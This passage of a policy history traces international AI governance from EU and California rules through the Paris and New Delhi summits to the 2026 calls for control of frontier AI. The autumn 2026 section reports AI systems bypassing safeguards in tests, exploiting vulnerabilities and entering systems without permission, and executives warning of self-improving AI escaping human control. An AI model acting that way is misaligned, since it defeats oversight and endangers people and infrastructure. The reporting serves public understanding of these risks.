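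Parts of the voluntary promise have become law in the EU, where the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework and set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Mistral must therefore give European regulators a framework, even though it has not published one.

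California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Of these rules, this one comes closest to enforcing a Seoul promise as the company wrote it. But it may encourage companies to write vague frameworks, which give them less to violate, and the maximum fine is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

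The law also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than some companies do. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Life Institute lists the same definition for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. An attack that killed 500 people would meet this definition but not OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". Anthropic handles the difference with two documents, one based on the legal figures and the other, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on more extreme dangers.

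### The network of institutes

In an annex to their Seoul declaration, the leaders of the EU and the same ten countries that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley stated their intention to cooperate on the science of AI safety (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day, a larger group of ministers agreed that AI safety institutes would share good practice and test data, and work towards compatible testing guidelines. In *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, Computer Weekly judged that the ministers' statement gave few specifics.

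The institutes had a practical reason to work together. Suppose two of them test how well the same model can write malicious code. One gives the model ten attempts at each task and the other gives it one, and they use different software to mark the answers. They could easily reach opposite conclusions, and neither could rely on the other's result without repeating the work.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the leaders' declaration in Seoul but did not become separate members of the network. Kenya became a member although it had not been part of the leaders' group. The network did not include China, which had the strongest developers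 outside the United States.

For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test on Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to learn how to test together. Meta had already released the model for anyone to download. The institutes compared results on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether the model invented facts instead of relying on a text it was given.

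In a second exercise, led by Singapore, members put harmful requests to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The requests covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The testers also compared an AI model's grading of the answers with that of human reviewers and found that its reliability varied too. These results matter for governments whose citizens mostly use AI in other languages than English, because a model that passed its tests in English could still be unsafe for them.

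A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Members examined fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information, and focused on problems with testing methods rather than on the models' scores. Governments at Bletchley had talked about checking frontier models before release, but the first two exercises used models that were already public, so the results could not have stopped a launch. The exercises did give institutes in countries without a frontier developer some practice in testing, which the Bletchley arrangements had not guaranteed them.

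### A name without "safety"

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The British government said in its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the new focus reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". MLex highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of both mandate and name.

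The official explanation is consistent with the joint exercises, which had focused on how to measure from the beginning. Politics probably played a part too. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier in 2025, and belonging to a network that kept the word would have been awkward. Governments can also agree on "measurement" more easily, because they can accept a common method for testing a model's hacking ability and still disagree about whether anyone should withhold the model from release.

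The network's stated purpose has also changed somewhat. Its members launched it in 2024 to advance AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, written before the New Delhi summit, says the purpose is to build trust and "support confident adoption" of AI. Good tests serve both aims, though a government keen on adoption may be less eager to look for results that would slow adoption. The members met again in Seoul in 2026. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that they produced a document on best practice in evaluation.

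## Paris, February 2025: investment and a fund for public-interest AI

Companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had until the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 to do so. The governments at the summit did not report which companies had met the deadline. They noted the commitments in half a sentence of their joint statement.

France hosted the meeting with India and called it the AI Action Summit. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* describes how the French organisers turned away from the earlier focus on safety. They set five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, so frontier risks, which had taken up most of the Bletchley agenda, were one part of one theme. Delegates must have spent a smaller share of their time on severe risks than at Bletchley, though the number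 of hours is hard to establish.

The wider agenda responded to a real complaint that unions and rights groups had made before Bletchley. It was also relevant to more governments, since most have no frontier developer to test but all have workers and power grids. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* nevertheless concluded that many of the critics' concerns remained. Adding topics did not in itself provide the mandatory safety commitments from companies or the bigger say for workers and the public that the critics had asked for.

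### What the signatories agreed to

The Paris Statement sets out six priorities: wider access to AI; open, ethical and safe systems; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. It then reports that founding members had launched a platform for public-interest AI, and that participants had discussed AI's energy use and recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

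The summit's statement requires little further action from governments. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the participants "have discussed", "recognize the need" and "look forward". They use the words "we will" once, to promise, without a date or budget, to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They also reaffirm a commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, but UN members had already agreed to both in 2024.

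Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, told the summit that his agency would launch an observatory on 10 April 2025 to gather data on AI's electricity needs, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. The agency opened it on that date. The observatory gives governments better figures on AI's electricity use but does not limit it.

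The statement contains almost nothing about severe risks. It uses the words "safe" and "safety" six times, but never next to a specific danger. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or frontier AI. Many of the same governments had warned of catastrophic harm fifteen months earlier.

The first list of signatories had 60 names: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. It included China, India and all 27 EU members. The EU governments had little time to consider the text, as the Council of the European Union opened a written vote on 5 February, extended it twice and closed it the next evening. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French president's office had said more countries might join. Later counts are slightly higher, such as the 64 in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive,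 open' approach to AI*.

Six of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration were missing from the first list of signatories in Paris: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States. The British and American absences mattered most because the two had run the first joint tests of frontier models.

### The American refusal

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The best guide to its thinking is Vice-President JD Vance's speech on the second day, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

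Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the administration would keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the preferred choice of other countries. It would also oppose excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure the technology created jobs for American workers. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, arguing that it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

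Vance's main argument was that rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, over start-ups, which may not survive the cost of compliance. He gave the example of the EU's data protection law, which he said had led some smaller firms to block European users. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the company.

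That question is sensible, but a company can profit from a rule against a real danger, and legislators can spare small firms, as California did when it aimed SB 53 at large frontier developers. The argument is also a weak reason to reject the Paris Statement, which contains no regulation and lists avoiding market concentration among its priorities.

Other parts of the speech suggest more likely reasons the United States did not sign. Vance attacked European rules on misinformation as a way of keeping adults from opinions their governments disliked, and the signatories had promised to work on information integrity. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, and China was signing. These are inferences that no American official confirmed.

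Emmanuel Macron, the French president, replied in his closing address, after Vance had left. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Macron also wanted to cut red tape but thought people would reject AI as unreliable without some regulation. So the two men disagreed mainly about whether rules would help or hinder the adoption of AI, and less about whether to speed it up. Vance's speech did not settle American policy for long, since the same administration had Anthropic restrict access to two models in 2026.

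### The British refusal

Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. A government spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

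The government never gave much more detail. In July 2025, Lord Effingham raised the matter in the House of Lords, and Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, replied in writing. She repeated the February explanation almost word for word and did not identify any sentence that Britain had wanted to add or remove (Twycross, 2025).

The British criticism describes the text accurately. The signatories did not mention national security, and on governance they mostly listed what other bodies were doing. But the declaration Britain had arranged at Bletchley was hardly more practical about governance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

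The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be more about signalling to markets and trade partners than a major change of policy. The government's concern about security was probably sincere too, because it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week. It's possible that ministers had a genuine objection to the text and would still have signed it if the Americans had.

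### Too weak for safety researchers

Several people who worry about severe risks agreed with Britain that something was missing. Yoshua Bengio, whose first full *International AI Safety Report* had just come out, said the evidence required leaders to take the risks much more seriously and that they had missed the chance to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called the summit a missed opportunity. Anthropic sells frontier models, so Vance's question about incumbents applies to Amodei, though not to Bengio.

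In the organisers' defence, about 60 governments were unlikely to agree on firm limits for frontier AI, and the smaller group at Bletchley had not set any either. A statement with stronger warnings might not have changed much.

Governments' inaction on the Seoul deadline is harder to excuse. They could have published a table showing which companies had met it, much as the Midas Project did a week later, without having to negotiate any new commitment. A government's assessment would have carried more weight, particularly with companies that hoped to sell to the public sector.

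### Private investment and public-interest money

In the week of the summit, Macron announced around $112 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with $400 million. Lomas, in *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building*, called the foundation's money "small beer" compared with the private investment, which was about 280 times as large.

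The money also serves different purposes. Data-centre investors expect a return and can delay or cancel a project if the market worsens, whereas Current AI's backers do not expect their money back. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, describes them as funders, not investors. The more than $100 billion "for AI" credited to the summit therefore consists almost entirely of commercial plans and is a poor measure of how much France spends on responsible AI.

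### Who paid for Current AI

Current AI's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), describes the $400 million as an initial investment and sets a target of $2.5 billion in total over five years. The announcement gives both figures in dollars, though some accounts use euros.

France is the only government whose contribution is known. It gave €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That is roughly a quarter of the starting sum. The announcement also lists nine partner countries but gives no amounts for them, so the public share could be higher than a quarter.

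The other main backers are companies and philanthropies, the latter including the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations and the AI Collaborative, which belongs to the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Google and Salesforce joined as "core partners". Hugging Face, Instacart and the Japanese start-up Sakana AI joined as "supporters", which suggests that they committed less, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025).

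Fortune called the $400 million an "initial endowment", which suggests that Current AI already held the money. A later job advertisement, Current AI's *Chief Operating Officer* (2026), describes the same total as "direct and aligned" funding. The advertisement does not define "aligned", but funders usually use the word for money that a partner itself spends on projects with similar aims. If that is what it means here, Current AI controls less than $400 million, and its partners might have spent some of the rest anyway.

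Fundraising also seems to have slowed. In July 2026, seventeen months after the launch, The Next Web reported that total commitments were still just over $400 million. Raising $2.5 billion at an even pace would have required about $700 million by then.

### How Current AI is run

The foundation began without permanent leaders. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and began advertising for its first chief executive in July (Current AI, 2025). Bdeir, who took the job, had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

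A year later, the foundation was looking for a chief operating officer who would support "the transition to a formal Board of Directors" and help it gain the status of an international organisation in France. Italy's caution about joining in February 2025 now looks reasonable. Until the board is in place, outsiders will struggle to tell how much influence a government or company gets for its money. This uncertainty matters more than usual because Google funds the foundation and also sells products that the foundation wants to offer an alternative to.

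### What it has funded

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the summit. It gave a total of $3.2 million, less than 1 per cent of the $400 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The foundation has also paid for staff and its own products.

The grants support datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools that work offline and keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and software for auditing AI systems. The auditing software comes closest to responsible AI research in the usual sense. None of the projects addresses the severe risks on the Bletchley agenda.

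When an interviewer asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir said that scale "is not always the measure". Her answer makes sense for language datasets, since a good one for a language with few speakers may cost fairly little, and a company has no commercial reason to build it. But her answer is harder to reconcile with a target of $2.5 billion and her stated goal of a free public alternative to the big companies' AI.

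The most visible product so far is Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that the foundation launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled it in seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that the chatbot does not present itself as a person or try to prolong conversations, shows users how much time and energy they have used, and lets them delete all their data with one click. These unusual features put some common ideas about responsible design into practice, but they will have little effect unless people use the chatbot, and The Next Web gives no user numbers.

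In India, Current AI worked with the government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages. The foundation has published the design so that others can build on it. All its language projects face the problem of who should own the recordings and texts that a community supplies. Bdeir says that some developers have trained models on missionaries' Bible translations in Indigenous languages before the communities had agreed. She admits that none of the foundation's grantees has fully solved this problem.

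## New Delhi, 2026: access, development and usage data

India hosted the fourth summit, which it called the AI Impact Summit, on 16–20 February 2026. It was the first host from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Indian government gave much of the programme to uses of AI in farming, health care, education and public services.

### Why India chose "impact"

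Most countries have no frontier developer. Their ministers are more likely to be deciding whether to buy an AI tool for clinics or schools, and whether it will work in local languages. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, present the summit's theme as an answer to such questions. They work at Carnegie India, a think tank that helped build one of the summit's products, and they view the event fairly favourably. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) adds another motive, the fear in many countries that cost, regulation or unsuitable products will shut them out of AI altogether.

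Over 100 countries took part in the working groups that prepared the New Delhi summit, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Unlike the Bletchley summit, it was open to the public, and some 300,000 people registered. S. Krishnan, a senior official at the technology ministry, said the aim was to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Brookings found the result "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The summit was also chaotic. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, describes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic addressing a hall more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

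It is less clear that the change of host gave poorer countries more power. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier development happens almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so other governments have no leverage over it. He is probably right about what companies train, but governments with large markets have some say over how companies behave inside them. On 10 February, days before the summit opened, India announced a binding rule that gives platforms as little as three hours to take down deepfakes.

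### Seven pillars

India divided the agenda into seven "chakras", or pillars, each with its own working group. The New Delhi Declaration has a short passage on each pillar that mentions at least one product.

| Pillar | Aim | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Cheaper and wider access to AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Spreading applications that work | Global AI Impact Commons |
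| Secure and trusted AI | Security and robustness | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
| Science | Access to AI research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Wider access to services and information | A platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human capital | Training and retraining | Principles on reskilling; a playbook on workforce development |
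| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles; a playbook on infrastructure |

The signatories "take note of" most of these products in the text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. Diplomats use the phrase to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The signatories did not promise to use or pay for any of the products.

The signatories did not mention frontier AI either, or use the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul text, six in the Paris Statement and none in the New Delhi text. The signatories called for a deeper understanding of security, without naming a specific danger, and recognised the importance of secure AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks.

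Governments had settled almost all of the declaration's text before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, matches the final version nearly word for word. India still published the declaration a day late, on 21 February. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said "we are just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026).

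The harder bargaining seems to have come earlier. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), from the advisory firm DGA Group, suggests that outside pressure softened parts of the text. Negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and the text omits "inclusivity", although it was central to Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. The draft of 10 February already has the new name.

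### Who signed, and why

On 21 February, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements, from 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). This brought the total to 91, the latest official figure, which the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) repeated in its issue for the second half of March. The embassy's list has only 89 because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

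Six countries had signed at Bletchley but were missing from the first Paris list. All except Turkey signed in New Delhi. Iran and Israel are both on the New Delhi list, as are Russia and Ukraine, which indicates how little the text requires of signatories.

The American government could sign the New Delhi Declaration because it left out two parts of the Paris text that the Americans had probably disliked, the promise on information integrity and the support for a UN dialogue on AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science official who led the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He accused the UN dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and listed climate and equity among the "obsessions" that he said become excuses for bureaucracy.

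Brookings concludes that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. The US signature on the declaration fits that conclusion. However, Kratsios also warned his audience against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic", and that description seems to apply to everything in the declaration.

Kratsios spent much of the speech on "AI sovereignty", which usually means a country's ability to build and control its own AI. He defined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant American technology. He argued that no country can realistically be self-sufficient in everything from chips to models. To help other countries buy from American companies, he announced new programmes at several public lenders and a Tech Corps of volunteers within the Peace Corps. A separate initiative would include partner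 countries' own AI companies in the export packages. He also announced work on standards for AI agents, partly to give the public confidence in the agents.

China wanted nearly the opposite on governance, but it could sign the same declaration because the text takes no side on global governance and its passages on access and skills suit Chinese policy well. *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (I-AIIG, Tsinghua University, 2026) records that Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology, presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and spoke of risks that countries must face together. He also promised support for AI development in the Global South. China contributed to the drafting through Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, who sat on the resilience working group and submitted recommendations on the summit's final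 documents.

The Chinese delegation was smaller and quieter than in Paris. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, gives the Chinese New Year holiday as one possible reason.

If the United States had refused to sign in Paris mainly because China was signing, it should have refused again in New Delhi. Britain had found the Paris Statement too weak on global governance and national security, yet it signed the New Delhi text, which mentions neither. The simplest explanation is that Britain preferred to side with Washington each time, though this is an inference from the two texts and the signatures.

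The EU signed with reservations. DGA Group reports that the EU withheld support from some of the products because it thought they duplicated work at the UN.

### Two commitments from companies

Thirteen AI companies signed a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture*, from the consultancy The Asia Group, dates it to 19 February and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and India's Sarvam AI among the signatories.

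The companies' first commitment was to publish "anonymized, aggregated insights" into how people use their systems, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. This is meant to help governments and researchers understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. According to The Asia Group, the deadline is the next summit, in June 2027.

Such data would be useful, because the companies hold the best records of what people do with AI and outsiders mostly rely on surveys. But its usefulness depends a lot on the categories each company picks. Suppose a labour ministry wants to know whether AI is replacing call-centre workers, and a company reports that 6 per cent of conversations concern customer service. The ministry can't tell whether workers are using the model to write better replies or employers are using it to replace them. It would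 need the figure broken down by type of user and by country, and other companies would have to count in the same way. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* asks for standardised monitoring that lets outsiders test and verify results, which goes well beyond aggregated insights from each company.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already been doing most of what the commitment describes. In February 2025, Anthropic launched a regular report on how people use Claude, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use that September.

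The second commitment is about testing AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. Companies and governments would work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for languages that existing tests neglect, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Companies keep "flexibility" over their tools and methods. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call this the first commitment of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it. An earlier ten-language exercise by the network of safety institutes had found that safeguards varied from one language to another.

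Set against the eight clauses that companies accepted in Seoul, the two commitments look like this:

| Seoul clause | Nearest equivalent in New Delhi |
|---|---|
| I. Assess a frontier model's risks before release | Evaluate how well systems work across languages and cultures |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
| III. Plan how to keep risks within them | None |
| IV. Stop if the risk stays too high | None |
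| V. Keep improving methods | Help develop tests for neglected languages |
| VI. Assign people and resources | None |
| VII. Publish how the commitments are being carried out | Publish aggregated usage data |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Work with governments on datasets and benchmarks |

The Seoul clauses missing from the New Delhi text are the ones that could lose companies money. Clause IV could stop a company from launching a product, while better performance in Hindi or Tamil should win it customers in a country of 1.4 billion people. A company might well have done most of what it promised in New Delhi anyway, for commercial reasons. However, the New Delhi text did not cancel the Seoul commitments, and companies that signed in Seoul are still expected to follow them.

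The language commitment has since turned out to matter for severe risks as well. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, whose members include several of the New Delhi signatories, cited it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some dangerous knowledge is mainly available in languages other than English, so a company that tests only in English may underestimate what its model can help an attacker find. The guidance describes how to build multilingual tests but does not report how given models perform in languages such as Bengali.

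### Repositories and playbooks

The Global AI Impact Commons, which opened at the summit, is an online collection of AI projects that have already helped people. Each entry uses the same format to list a project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether it would work there. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in Africa. Singh and colleagues say it transfers easily because the countries share a common-law tradition and the tool needs few resources. The African trials are encouraging for the tool, but they don't show that anyone found it through the Commons.

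In April 2026, Singh and colleagues were still calling for a permanent institution with stable funding to check new entries in the Commons and update old ones. They also want the Commons to include failed projects. A health ministry choosing between two diagnostic tools, for example, would benefit from knowing that another country had abandoned one of them.

Of the summit's outcomes, the Trusted AI Commons, a planned store of tools and tests for checking AI systems, is the closest to AI safety. It had not opened to the public by late February 2026, but DGA Group counted its adoption as the summit's only concrete progress on standards and evaluation. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI has 25 endorsements, compared with 91 for the declaration that takes note of it. Governments may consult the playbooks on workforce and infrastructure or ignore them.

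### Investment pledges and public money

The Indian government announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion, plus $20 billion in venture capital for advanced technology. Two Indian conglomerates account for most of the infrastructure money. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035 for renewable-powered data centres. These are commercial plans, like the French pledges a year earlier.

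*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts a public fund for start-ups at $1.1 billion, less than half a per cent of the infrastructure pledges. The fund is meant to help companies grow. India pays for responsible AI research through the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, but none of the figures announced at the summit shows how much it spends on that research.

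The pledges also test the summit's voluntary principles on efficient AI, which encourage developers to measure and limit their use of energy and water. India signed up to the principles, and its Economic Survey had warned that building data centres rapidly could severely strain the power grid and groundwater. Yet Singh and colleagues point out that a company can build a data centre in India without a full environmental impact assessment, and that the official efficiency guidelines carry no penalties.

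### Retreat or correction

IAPS regards the company commitments as a retreat from Seoul and the declaration as part of governments' continuing move away from frontier AI. Its best evidence is the contrast with what executives said that week. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That was more oversight than any of the 91 signatories had called for in writing. IAPS concedes, though, that the Seoul commitments had achieved little in practice.

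Researchers still discussed severe risks on the sidelines of the summit. Yoshua Bengio presented the new *International AI Safety Report*, and a Chinese government delegate attended a side event on frontier safety that Brookings co-hosted. DGA Group heard much talk of weapons, hacking and loss of control at such events, but very little from political leaders on the main stage.

Others saw the summit as a correction. In Singh and colleagues' view, it established that getting AI to the people who need it is a proper subject for international cooperation and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have had the tagline "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and that she liked the change.

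This reading fits the summit's results on languages better than its results on harms. The companies made a promise about neglected languages that no earlier summit had produced. But the critics of Bletchley had also wanted governments to deal with the damage AI was already doing, and the New Delhi Declaration does not mention bias, privacy or human rights. It mentions jobs only in connection with skills and retraining. Mishi Choudhary, a lawyer and civil liberties activist, said she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists".

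## Autumn 2026: governments and companies return to frontier risks

The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Governments and companies returned to frontier risks outside the summit series. Seven months after India published the declaration, leaders of 20 countries called for human control over frontier AI. AI executives raised the same concern at the UN Security Council two days later, and two more international meetings on severe risks followed in November.

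### The Call for Control

By mid-September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, was contacting colleagues abroad about AI. A week earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had written on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow development. Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also given warnings. In response, Støre said in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have intervened if the heads of three arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products.

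Norway could do little by itself, because the companies are American. Støre therefore drew up an international appeal with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. They published it on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly.

The signatories gave their reasons in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They said AI systems had recently bypassed safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. They also said leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace anyone's ability to manage the risks. The signatories did not name an incident, but their description fits the Hugging Face break-in of that summer.

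They made three demands:

- Companies should develop open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

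The first demand, which the leaders addressed to companies, does not say who would make the testing mandatory. A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can require it to. The third demand is the most ambitious, although a UN member can "explore" an institution for years without creating one. At Bletchley, governments had not created any body to check progress, and in New Delhi the proposal for an international agency had come from Sam Altman of OpenAI rather than a group of governments.

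Published counts of the signatories differ slightly. The launch press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of Finland, 2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The 22 include two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so either another country had joined or the count included Finland twice.

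The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. As of 22 September, it did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The leaders who signed could influence what companies sell in their countries, but they therefore had little say over how the strongest models are trained. The same week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20.

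### Executives at the Security Council

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that week, compared with three in 2017.

On 23 September the heads of three of the largest AI companies told a Security Council meeting on AI that increasingly powerful systems might soon improve themselves, escape human control and threaten international security. *Pour le bien de l'humanité*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI both called for global regulation.

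At the Paris summit, JD Vance asked whether a rule that a large company asks for would serve the public or the company. That question applies here too. But executives rarely describe their own products as a danger to everyone, and that summer's incidents gave their warnings some support.

The audience also mattered because the Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which no AI summit can do. The United States and China have permanent seats, so their diplomats received the warnings even though neither government had joined the Call. However, each can veto a resolution, and a briefing does not commit a government to anything.

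### Who signed in Paris

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, held the next meeting on 9 November at the Élysée Palace, with many participants joining by video. It was the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts attendance at about 50 and names Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the participants. Macron said he held the meeting because AI was advancing rapidly and posed "real risks to our collective security".

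France published the resulting text as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the signatories:

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain | Anthropic |
| Canada | Black Forest Labs |
| Finland | Cohere |
| France | Domyn |
| Japan | Hugging Face |
| Netherlands | Microsoft |
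| Norway | Mistral AI |
| Sierra Leone | OpenAI |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia |

Press reports gave other figures. Stanciuc counted ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, and six countries, not including Japan, Sierra Leone or Britain. Two weeks later Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

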